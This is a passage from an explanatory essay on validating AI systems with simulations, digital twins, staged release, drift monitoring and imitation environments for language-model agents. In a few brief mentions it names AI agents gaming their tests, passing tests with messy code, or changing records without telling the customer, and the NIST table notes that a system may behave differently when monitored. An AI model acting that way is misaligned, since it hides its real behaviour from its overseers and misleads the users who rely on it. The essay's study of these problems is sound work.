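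Besides running trials with a missing chiller in milder weather, the team can study near misses, which happen more often than failures. European Commission research, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, used driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Near misses are less informative when the worst failures have different causes from the near misses. For example, a hall that often reaches 26.6 °C on hot afternoons may be in more danger from a burst pipe.

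A failure in the twin is also easier to check than a long run without failures. If the controller overheats an inlet in one simulated situation, the team can often reproduce part of that situation in the real hall. No single trial can confirm a million simulated days of success, and those days include only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to simulate.

### A fighter aircraft and an airspace

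A test on real equipment can still leave out much of the deployment environment. The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 fighter that an AI agent can fly, and its recent flights supported the Air Combat Evolution programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Using a real aircraft removes the need to simulate the airframe, the engine and the surrounding air. But *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that VISTA doesn't integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. Flying well in VISTA is therefore strong evidence that an agent can handle the aircraft, but much weaker evidence that it could find and fight an enemy.

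Later programmes are meant to remove some of these simplifications. VENOM plans to use F-16s in their operational configuration as flying test beds, and AIR plans to study several agents at once when each has only partial information. The same paper describes the present assessment process as slow and introduces Tunnel, a simulated environment for discovering agents' abilities and limits sooner. Using Tunnel moves work back to the cheapest stage, where a crash damages no aircraft, but Tunnel's errors then need to be checked in flight.

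Air traffic control has an advantage here because it already introduces human controllers to the real environment in stages. Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic services. It has built a twin of the UK's en route airspace, where aircraft fly between airports, mainly to develop AI controllers. According to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), the project assesses these agents with a framework inspired by the basic training course for NATS's human trainees. The twin also includes the artificial airspaces that NATS uses for training, so agents can attempt the same kinds of exercises as trainees.

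The twin is probabilistic and represents a range of possible outcomes. Two aircraft may climb at different rates after the same instruction, so an agent trained with perfectly predictable aircraft could leave too little room between them. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) also cites the project's work on testing agents with people in the loop, which adds some of the human behaviour that a simulation of aircraft leaves out.

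A course designed for humans gives the project a standard that it didn't invent to suit its own agents, but that standard may not be sufficient. Examiners can assume that a trainee who does well in ten exercises understands what a collision is, which may not be true of software. Trainees who pass also handle live traffic beside an instructor before they work alone. An agent with the same marks has completed the equivalent of simulator training and still has to go through shadow operation and limited control.

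### How UN rules treat simulation in driving

Automated driving has the most detailed rules on when simulation counts as evidence. They come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle forum includes the US, China and Japan.

Regulation 171 is already in force and covers systems that assist a driver. Its fifth annex sets out how a manufacturer should show that its simulation toolchain, the programs it tests with, is credible. The manufacturer describes the toolchain's intended use, assumptions and known limits. As in the medical-device standard V&V 40, the amount of scrutiny depends on the simulation's influence and the possible harm.

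The manufacturer then checks the code, estimates numerical errors, and varies the inputs to find which parameters affect the results most. For validation, it compares virtual tests with physical ones, using measures such as how often the sensors detect an object, when braking starts and how much time remains before a collision. It has to justify the tolerance it uses. It also works out how uncertainty in the model's data, parameters and structure affects the results, and adds safety margins to match, like the cooling team's 0.8-degree margin below the temperature limit.

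An assessor audits the documents and may run tests. If the virtual results don't match the physical ones well enough, the assessor can ask the manufacturer to repeat the virtual or physical tests. Much of the annex is worded as recommendations. One is that the validation scenarios should give confidence that the toolchain will perform the same way in scenarios that weren't tested. This is very hard to meet, because no list of tests can establish it without an argument for why the untested scenarios are similar to the tested ones.

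In June 2026, UN regulators adopted two newer sets of rules for self-driving cars. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. One set, UN Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early December. Under a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The other is a global technical regulation, and each country decides how to apply it. The US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, takes part in that one.

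Both rely on a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft global rules, describes this as structured claims, arguments and evidence that the risk is not unreasonable. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes Regulation 185 as requiring that their combined coverage be sufficient to support the safety case. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in stressing this. Still, the requirement addresses the weakness in the 300 clean days, because a manufacturer with a million sunny miles would also have to show evidence about rain.

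The rules set no fixed level of accuracy for a simulation. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, an article from the simulation company rFpro, London writes that the quality must be proportionate to the risk and that manufacturers must explain any differences between simulated and real results. London suspects that regulators avoided a threshold because accuracy depends heavily on how each user configures the software.

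The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the US, supported the global rules but criticised the sections on simulation. It argued that these sections prescribe too much of the process, including the qualifications of individual staff, without defining how much validation is "sufficient".

The second complaint is the stronger one. A single accuracy threshold for every simulator would make little sense, since an error that is harmless on a motorway may matter in a car park. But without any benchmark, much depends on whether the authority has the expertise to reject a weak argument, and the Alliance doubts that outside testers will always have it. Regulators are still working on this. GlobalAutoRegs lists a November 2026 guidance document on how to provide the evidence, and the working group plans more work on credibility and testing.

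### The cost of going slowly

Staged release delays a system that may already be good enough, and the delay can do harm if, for example, an automated car is safer than the drivers it would replace. It still exposes people to a system that may not be ready, including pedestrians near the first test cars, who never agreed to take part.

The delay can be worth accepting because it limits the damage from a single fault. Suppose a company has 100 data centres in one region, and its new controller has a fault that appears on the first day above 30 °C. If every data centre has the controller, all 100 overheat on the same afternoon, at a cost of $20 million. If only one has it, the cost is $200,000. Waiting two months to install it in the other 99 loses about $1.3 million in savings, so the wait is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is more than about 7%.

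This works only if those two months include a hot day. A trial from January to February would cost almost as much and miss the fault, which would then appear in all 100 halls in summer. The team should therefore move on only when the trial has covered the required conditions and run for a minimum number of days. This can sometimes be faster too, for instance if the team runs the first trial in whichever hall has the hottest weather.

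Comparing costs with savings isn't enough when people could be hurt, because those who bear the risk may get none of the savings. Stages can reduce their exposure by keeping speeds low, areas small and a trained person ready to intervene, but there is some risk whenever the system has any control. If even one failure would be intolerable and the team can't show that the fallback would catch it, the system should stay in shadow operation.

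## Monitoring the deployed system and updating the twin

The evidence from a staged release applies to the hall as it was during the trials. Over the next few years, dust builds up on the cooling coils, a thermometer starts to read low, and customers install hotter servers. Each change can make the twin less accurate, even if nobody modifies the twin or the controller. Engineers call this gradual loss of accuracy "drift".

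Drift is common but not inevitable. Vela and colleagues found that performance got worse over time in 91% of 128 combinations of AI model and dataset. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) reports this figure but warns against reading it as the share of deployed tools that will degrade.

### Losses after release

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to score more than 5 million patients on their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. It trained the algorithm on records from 2016 and released it in January 2019. For *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores for each year from 2016 to 2020 and followed the 10% of patients with the highest scores. The share of these patients who went into hospital or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% in the first year to 14.3% in the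 last, which amounts to 18,288 more false alarms. Performance did not drift significantly before the period that included the pandemic. According to an HMP Global Learning Network interview with one of the researchers, false positives among palliative care referrals rose from 61% to 69%.

The algorithm flagged about 48% of patients at risk in both years, so it hadn't become much worse at finding them. But the share of all patients who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Because the cut-off always selects the top 10% of patients, more of those it selected were false alarms. On Kolla and colleagues' figures, the lower rate accounts for nearly all of the algorithm's decline.

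A check on ranking alone would therefore have missed the problem. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* gives a starker example of this, using an algorithm that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Over six simulated years, the algorithm ranked patients slightly better than it had in training, but its average error in predicting the number of beds needed each day rose from 0.04 to 7.42. A hospital that uses the algorithm to plan beds has to monitor the error in the predicted bed count.

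Software can change much faster than coils get dirty. In August 2025 a fault at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI systems, sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing then increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people using the programming tool Claude Code had at least one message misrouted. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic's evaluations failed to capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the live systems.

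Anthropic had more trouble the following spring. After several weeks of tests had shown no harm, engineers added an instruction that limited the length of Claude Code's replies. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it. Separately, a bug made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) explains that unrelated experiments, one of them internal, made this bug hard to reproduce. More of Anthropic's staff will now use the exact version that customers get.

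### The Lucas critique

Unlike dust, which doesn't respond to a forecast, people may change their behaviour because of a policy, and then the policy makes the model wrong. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas raised this objection, now called the Lucas critique, to the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. The equations in those models summarise how people decide what to buy and produce. Those decisions depend partly on what people expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the behaviour that the equations describe.

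Suppose firms produce 0.5% more for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds their expectations, because they mistake a general rise in prices for extra demand for their own goods. Inflation has averaged 2% for years, so firms expect 2%. In years when it reached 3%, output was 0.5% higher. A model fitted to these records predicts that permanent inflation of 6% would raise output by 2%. But once firms expect 6%, output returns to normal.

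Lucas argued that accurate short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can compare policies. Forecasters at the time kept adjusting their equations to remove recent errors, which improved the next forecast but did not fix their cause. He was more hopeful about fixed rules that people understand, because economists can then try to estimate how behaviour depends on the rule.

### Performative prediction

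The same thing can happen in the invented data centre. Nights are quiet, with the servers at 40% load, and the controller uses warmer water then. The owner decides to sell computing more cheaply on nights when the twin forecasts a low load. Each point by which the forecast falls below 80% cuts the price enough to attract another half a point of load:

actual load = 40 + 0.5 × (80 − forecast)

On the first night the twin forecasts a load of 40%, as in all the old logs. Customers see the low price and move work to the night, and the load reaches 60%. The controller has set the water too warm for this load, although the twin's physics is still correct.

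The team retrains the forecast on the new data. It now predicts 60%, so the discount shrinks and the load is only 50%. The next forecast of 50% produces a load of 55%, and after a few more rounds the forecast and the load settle at about 53%. But if customers change their load by 1.2 points instead of half a point for each point of change in the forecast, and the price also rises when the forecast is above 80%, retraining makes the load swing more widely, from 88% to 30% and then to almost 100%.

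Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Their main example is a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because it predicts a high risk of default, which makes default more likely. They prove that repeated retraining settles if people's response is weak enough and the loss function is smooth and curved enough. Otherwise it may never settle. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a remedy that slows retraining to prevent large jumps. In the data centre, the forecast settles at about 62%, even with the stronger response, if it moves only halfway towards the latest load each time.

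Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast "performatively stable" when retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. A stable forecast need not have the smallest possible error, as their example of a biased coin shows. Suppose the coin's chance of heads is 70% plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is about 77%, which matches the coin's resulting chance of heads. But a forecast of 90% has a smaller average squared error (0.170 compared with 0.179), even though the coin then lands heads only 80% of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the forecast's inaccuracy adds. A system that minimises its error after release may therefore end up pushing people towards predictable behaviour. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) also gives a case where retraining converges on a stable forecast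 that has the largest error of any forecast.

### Recording predictions before acting

To notice any of these changes, the team needs a record of what the twin predicted before the controller acted. Each entry lists the time, the conditions, the versions of the twin and the controller, the chosen action and the predicted result. The software adds the measured result later and leaves the prediction unchanged, even if the team has updated the twin since.

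The twin has to predict the result of the action that the controller takes. Suppose the twin predicts that an inlet will reach 27.5 °C if the water stays at 16 °C. The controller switches to 13 °C, and the inlet reaches only 25 °C. Comparing 27.5 with 25 would count a successful decision as a prediction error of 2.5 degrees. Medical predictions have the same problem, because a warning may lead to treatment that prevents the predicted illness. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) recommends predicting what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment.

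A forecast can stay accurate while the policy based on it does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to cancer patients with a good predicted chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a poor outlook, so they no longer get the treatment. But their tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so they now die sooner, and the algorithm separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. The cooling team should therefore monitor temperatures and savings as well as the twin's errors.

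### A worked alarm

Every day at noon, the cooling team's software picks an inlet at random and subtracts the twin's prediction from the measured temperature. When the team released the controller, these errors averaged zero and had a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The last 25 errors average +0.3 °C, so the hall is running warmer than predicted. If the readings are independent, the standard error of their mean is:

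0.5/√25 = 0.1 °C

The mean is three standard errors from zero. If nothing had changed, a mean at least this far from zero, in either direction, would occur about once in 370 checks. This is strong evidence that the twin's errors no longer average zero. Their true average is probably between 0.1 and 0.5 °C.

The result doesn't identify the cause, which could be dirty coils, hotter servers or thermometers that now read too high. It also doesn't show that the controller is unsafe. The 0.5 °C tolerance applies to the hottest inlet, and a random sample of inlets provides little information about that one. It could be 1 °C warmer than predicted, or exactly as predicted.

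The calculation also depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the team had used 25 consecutive readings from one inlet, taken 15 minutes apart, a single warm afternoon could have affected them all. If 90% of each error carried over to the next reading, the standard error would be about 0.35 °C, and a mean of 0.3 °C would be unremarkable.

With an alarm threshold of three standard errors, each check of 25 readings has only an even chance of detecting a true average error of 0.3 °C. A threshold of two standard errors would catch this shift 84% of the time, but about one check in 22 would be a false alarm. Even at three standard errors, testing 200 inlets separately every 25 days would produce about eight false alarms a year. The team also needs an alarm for single readings, since a stuck valve can overheat the hall long before 25 days have passed.

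### Deciding in advance what an alarm means

The team should decide how to respond to each kind of alarm beforehand, just as it set the twin's tolerances before testing. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* (2026) recommends that hospitals review, recalibrate, retrain, restrict or withdraw a failing system, depending on the risk. The cooling team might agree on the following rules, where the thresholds are again invented examples.

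| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The mean of 25 daily errors passes 0.3 °C, but the hottest inlet is within tolerance | Find the cause, and recalibrate the twin if the thermometers are right |
| The twin reads the hottest inlet more than 0.5 °C too low | Restrict the controller to conditions where the twin still meets the tolerance, then repair the twin and retrain |
| The twin is accurate, but the saving stays below 5% for three months | Retrain the controller, which now costs more than it saves |
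| An inlet passes 27 °C, or the safety system takes over twice in a month | Restrict the controller to the last range that worked |
| Either happens again within that range | Withdraw the controller and let the operators run the hall |

Recalibrating the twin changes nothing in the hall until the team retrains the controller in the twin and takes the new controller through the release stages. Retraining is the wrong response to a faulty thermometer, because the controller would learn to correct for a fault that a technician could fix in ten minutes. *High Time for Pathology AI* likewise treats retraining as an option after investigating the cause, and recommends a rollback plan with every update.

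### What NIST found about monitoring

Few organisations have such a settled procedure. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected the difficulties for NIST, which published their report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, in March as NIST AI 800-4. They held three online workshops with government, academic and industry experts in April and May 2025, and reviewed 87 papers. (The report gives a total of more than 250 participants, but its attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks into six categories of monitoring, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way.

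| Category | Question | Examples of gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Drift is hard to detect, and good records of the right answers are scarce |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs are scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | There is little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
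| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | An AI system may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Rules are complex and changing, and few organisations track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Measures of benefit are missing, and openly released AI models are hard to follow |

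The cooling team's thermometer checks cover only functionality. Human factors monitoring is needed to detect whether the night staff have stopped looking at the controller because it has worked for a year.

Rao and colleagues use "gap" for a neglected area and "barrier" for a known obstacle. Some gaps and barriers apply to every category. Participants wanted trusted standards for monitoring, better sharing of information about incidents, and more access to the inner workings of AI systems. They also described products that change faster than anyone can check them, commercial pressure to release quickly, high costs, a shortage of qualified staff, and the risk that monitoring will invade users' privacy. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?", and participants did not agree on how often monitoring should happen or who should do it.

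The report catalogues problems and doesn't test solutions. It records what experts mentioned, which may differ from what causes the most harm. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject.

### Updating the twin with the controller's own data

After a year, the cooling team wants to update the twin with thousands of new measurements. But these cover only the conditions the controller chose. Suppose it kept the water between 16 and 18 °C all year. The original twin used a straight line, fitted to trials from 10 to 18 °C, to predict the hottest inlet temperature at a typical load. The real relationship is slightly curved. The team refits the line using only the past year's data.

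| Water (°C) | True inlet temperature (°C) | Original twin (°C) | Updated twin (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 18.8 |
| 12 | 21.0 | 21.1 | 20.4 |
| 14 | 22.2 | 22.4 | 22.0 |
| 16 | 23.6 | 23.7 | 23.6 |
| 18 | 25.2 | 25.0 | 25.2 |

The updated twin matches all the new data, so every check on recent measurements will show an improvement. But its error with water at 10 °C has grown from 0.2 to 1.2 degrees, which is more than the safety margin. The controller needs water that cold when it is very hot outside or a chiller has failed.

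The team can keep the old trials in the dataset, but the equipment may have aged since they were run. It can also run the water at 10 or 12 °C for a few hours each month, which wastes a little electricity but doesn't endanger any servers. Before replacing the original twin, the team should compare both versions with measurements from the whole range.

A controller can also miss changes for the better. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) tested Dreamer, an AI agent that learns a world model from its own experience and trains inside it. After the agent had learned to cross a maze while avoiding lava, Balloch made the lava safe, which opened a shortcut, but the agent never found it. When safe lava became harmful instead, the agent adapted fully. The likely reason for the difference is that its usual route took it into the harmful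 lava but never onto the safe shortcut. Similarly, if the owner fitted new panels that made 19 °C water safe, a controller that never went above 18 °C would collect no data to show it. The twin's predictions for colder water could still be correct, so no alarm would sound.

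## Training and testing language-model agents in imitation environments

A digital twin copies a particular building or machine, so its developers can check it against the original. Language-model agents, which are AI systems that carry out computer tasks by clicking, typing and running programs, usually have no such twin. Developers train and test them in imitation environments such as copied websites, mock offices, code repositories with automatic tests, and conversations in which a second language model plays the customer. Each simplifies the environment where the agent will work, and an agent can do well in it by relying on something that isn't true in the real environment.

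Suppose the owner of the invented data centre also wants an agent to answer customers' emails and change their server bookings. An untrained agent can't practise on real bookings, because one mistake could take a customer's website offline. So the developers copy the booking site, fill it with made-up accounts, and have a language model write the customers' emails.

### What each copy leaves out

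| Environment | What it reproduces | What it often leaves out | A habit that would fail in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied website | Pages, buttons and a database | Timeouts, checks for bots, redesigns | Assuming that a click worked because clicks always have |
| Mock office | Files, emails and calendars | Colleagues who misread a message or change their minds | Sending an email and treating the matter as settled |
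| Code repository with tests | The program and a check on its results | The people who review and maintain the code | Writing whatever passes the tests, however messy |
| Simulated customer | A request and replies to questions | Vagueness, impatience, missing details | Waiting for the customer to volunteer the booking number |

Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fara-1.5* that it is hard to train agents on live websites because tasks go out of date, some sites restrict bots, and many tasks need a login, which is dangerous to give to a half-trained agent. So they built six copies of services such as email, calendars and online marketplaces. They recorded people using the real kind of service, and a coding agent then wrote a working copy from the recordings. People reviewed each copy and sent faults back to be fixed, usually for three to five rounds.

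In such a copy, the agent can send an email or make a purchase, and the software resets the database afterwards. Developers can also check exactly which records changed, which is better evidence of success than a screenshot. The email copy contains the mock inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, with project threads and matching calendar invitations.

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* describes a quicker method, in which a coding agent rebuilds a site from screenshots. According to the 2026 paper, the copy isn't identical to the original but keeps the structure needed for training. But a screenshot of a payment page doesn't show what happens when the bank rejects the card, so the coding agent has to guess or leave that part out.

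Some imitation environments deliberately leave out features of the live web. According to *Weblica* (2026), timeouts and bot detection make training on live sites unstable, and changes to the sites make tests hard to repeat. A copy that always loads and never changes avoids these problems, but an agent trained only on the copy gets no practice in recovering from a page that fails to load.

### Timothy B. Lee's argument

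The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (5 November 2026) that differences of this kind explain why AI has advanced so unevenly. The robotics company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and the real robot then walked without further adjustment. Hammering a nail is harder to learn this way, because a small error in the simulated forces between hand and hammer can reward a grip that fails in reality. The head of another robotics company explained the difference to Lee's colleague by saying that "the floor doesn't do anything".

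Lee extends this to work done on computers. The rules of Go are the same in training and in a match, so an AI system could practise against itself and then beat people. A programming language also has exact rules, so code that runs in training will run elsewhere. In mathematics, AI systems can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, and mathematicians are likely to accept a proof that passes. But nearly every office job involves other people, whom Lee considers almost impossible to simulate. Lee therefore doubts the common forecast that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

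The argument accounts well for the order in which the abilities arrived, but it combines two obstacles that may have different solutions. Mathematics has both an exact training environment and answers that software can mark. A legal brief is written in an ordinary word processor, which is easy to copy, but no program can reliably tell whether the brief is good. Better automatic graders for finished documents could remove the main obstacle if it is scoring, but they won't be enough if it is predicting how a judge or a client will react.

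### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Programming should be well suited to imitation environments. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known coding benchmarks, consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects, according to the research group Epoch AI. An agent receives the code and a bug report, and automatic tests check its fix.

Four active maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 repairs written by five AI systems, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. The adjustment divides each AI system's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. On average,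 the adjusted rate was 24 percentage points below the test score.

Some rejected repairs were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or didn't properly fix the bug, so the tests had missed functional faults as well as poor style.

These figures probably overstate the problem for current agents. The newest AI system tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Each agent also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to a reviewer's comments, and clearer instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. Test scores may have been rising faster than acceptance by maintainers, but the evidence for this largely disappeared when the comparison included only the best AI system at each date.

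Lee is right that a copied repository reproduces a program's behaviour almost perfectly, but it leaves out the person who has to work with the code. An agent trained only on test results is not rewarded for writing readable code, and optimisation may even favour a tangled fix if it passes slightly more often.

### Simulated and human customers

τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, leaves out people altogether. A language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop, the agent tries to help, and software checks whether the final records are correct. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people took over the customer's role in all 165 tasks. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues then compared the results with those from 31 simulated customers.

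The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose language models that played the customer, reaching 77.8% with one of them. The simulated customers tended to give all their details at once and rarely showed annoyance. The table compares GPT-4o as the customer with the human participants.

| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o | People |
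|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Changing approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Making a simulated customer more realistic is hard. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on their findings, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Four language models that other developers had trained to imitate users or write more like people didn't close the gap either. The agent succeeded less often with these models than with people, apparently because the models were bad at following the script. More capable language models weren't reliably better at playing the customer.

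The human participants were also pretending to want a refund or a flight. A real customer who has missed a connection may be much less patient, so even the 63.6% figure could be too high for actual use.

Changing the model that simulates the customer can raise an agent's score as much as a real improvement in the agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 shopping tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anyone who compared two agents' published scores without checking which model simulated the customer could mistake a gap of that size for progress.

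Seshadri and colleagues also asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to try 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, from tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks that it had always completed, so the simulated average was 50% by design. The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with the American participants, which is close to that average, but the gaps were larger at some difficulty levels. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks that it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on those that it had completed in three runs out of five.

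Part of that mismatch may be luck, much as in the optimiser's curse. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks would probably have looked easier in a second set of simulated runs.

The average also hid differences between groups of people, which a test with one simulated customer would not have revealed. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the latter figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

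In Zhou and colleagues' study, people's judgements of success also differed from the automatic check's results. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that the check had marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it had passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. On these figures, about 68% of all conversations were successes according to people and about 64% according to the check, but the two verdicts differed on nearly half of the individual conversations.

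The data centre's booking agent would have the same problems. If its simulated customers always include their booking number, it gains nothing in training by asking for one. If its reward depends only on the final records, it may learn to make the right change without telling the customer, who then writes again to ask what happened.

### The case for training in imperfect environments

Lee's critics can point out that a training environment can be useful without closely matching reality. An agent that learns to read a form, notice an error message and check its own work on a copied site can use those skills on sites it has never seen. A small amount of real experience may then supply what the copies lacked, as it did for the laboratory robots in *TwinBridge*.

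Language models also start with an advantage over robots. Before they enter any imitation environment, they have learned from a vast amount of text written by people, including complaints, negotiations and apologies, so they don't have to learn how customers behave from the simulated customer alone. Once developers release an agent, its conversations with real users can provide more training data, if the users agree.

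The results with human customers give this view some support. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent's success rate was at most about 14 points lower with people than with simulated customers. That is a serious error in a test score, but most of the agent's ability carried over to human customers.

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports an experiment in which developers trained one small web agent on unchecked synthetic websites and another on synthetic websites that had passed a verification step. The second agent did better on three outside benchmarks, by 6.2, 14.2 and 16.5 percentage points. Better rewards during training may explain part of the improvement. The largest gains came on the two benchmarks whose sites most resembled the training sites, which suggests that the skills were only partly general. All three benchmarks (WebArena-style tasks, WebShop and MiniWoB++) also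 use imitation websites, so the experiment measured transfer from some imitations to others.

Awadallah and colleagues tested their agents on live sites. Their mid-sized agent completed 63.4% of 300 tasks across 136 popular websites, up from about 34% for its predecessor. But the new agent was trained on both copied and live sites, and they had also improved the AI system that demonstrated the tasks and the software that checked the demonstrations. The result shows that copied sites can be part of a successful training method, but not how much they contributed or how well an agent trained on them alone would have done.

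They also argue that the variety of environments matters more than the number of practice runs, and that shallow copies add little no matter how many runs they produce. Similarly, in the robot results, training on varied objects helped most when the robot had to work in unfamiliar places.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has also studied work that is hard to score. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

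METR's tests now include more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article. AI systems remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one such task, AI systems designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, AI systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

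These results fit Lee's prediction of slower progress where work is hard to simulate, but they don't refute the reply, because a low score at one date doesn't show how fast an ability is improving. Neither task requires the AI system to deal with another person over several days, the part of office work Lee considers hardest to copy. A more direct test would train one agent with simulated customers only, give another a few hundred human conversations as well, and compare them on new human customers. If the second agent scored nearly as well with them as with simulated customers, a little real data would have been enough, at least for customer service.

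The evidence so far supports a modest version of Lee's view. A gap between the training environment and real use slows progress and inflates scores, but it doesn't prevent learning. Forecasts about whole professions depend on how quickly companies can collect real data in each one, and on how much harm an agent's early mistakes would do there.

### Tests built from records of real use

Developers can also build tests from records of real work, as SWE-bench Verified does. Real bug reports contain odd wording and unexpected details that invented tasks tend to lack, but their writers didn't intend them as test questions. OpenAI, reviewing coding benchmarks of this kind, notes that reports and repairs often came out of long discussions between contributors. The description, the accepted code and the tests may therefore not form a self-contained task. A test written to check one repair can also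 reject a different repair that works.

That second problem seems to have been rare in SWE-bench Verified. The four maintainers also looked at a few repairs that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and found a valid repair for only one of those bugs.

Another risk of using public records is that an AI system may have read the answers during training. Epoch AI warns that this makes it uncertain whether scores on SWE-bench Verified carry over to private code, and adds that the benchmark mainly tests simple fixes in a few well-known projects. A company can avoid the first problem by using its own unpublished records, but it has to remove its customers' personal details, which makes the records somewhat less realistic.

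Conversations are harder to reuse than code. Suppose the data centre has 5,000 old email exchanges between customers and staff. The developers can give the agent a customer's first email and grade its reply. They can't then continue with the customer's second email, because the customer was answering a member of staff, and the agent may have written something different. Shadow operation of the cooling controller had the same limit. The developers have to either grade one reply at a time or rely on a simulated customer to finish the conversation.

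The old emails also show only what customers asked human staff to do. Once people learn that an agent replies within seconds at 3 a.m., they may send it shorter, vaguer and more frequent requests. A test built from last year's records would miss that change, so developers need to keep adding recent conversations.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers compare many agents using simulated customers, then have people try a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and both easy and hard cases, and report whether the agents rank in the same order. SureSim's correction for robots would also work here. Suppose the booking agent succeeds in 78% of 1,000 simulated conversations. On 100 of those tasks, picked at random, it succeeds 80% of the time with the simulated customer and 65% of the time with people. Its estimated success rate with people is then 78 + (65 − 80) = 63%.

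### When the AI system recognises the test

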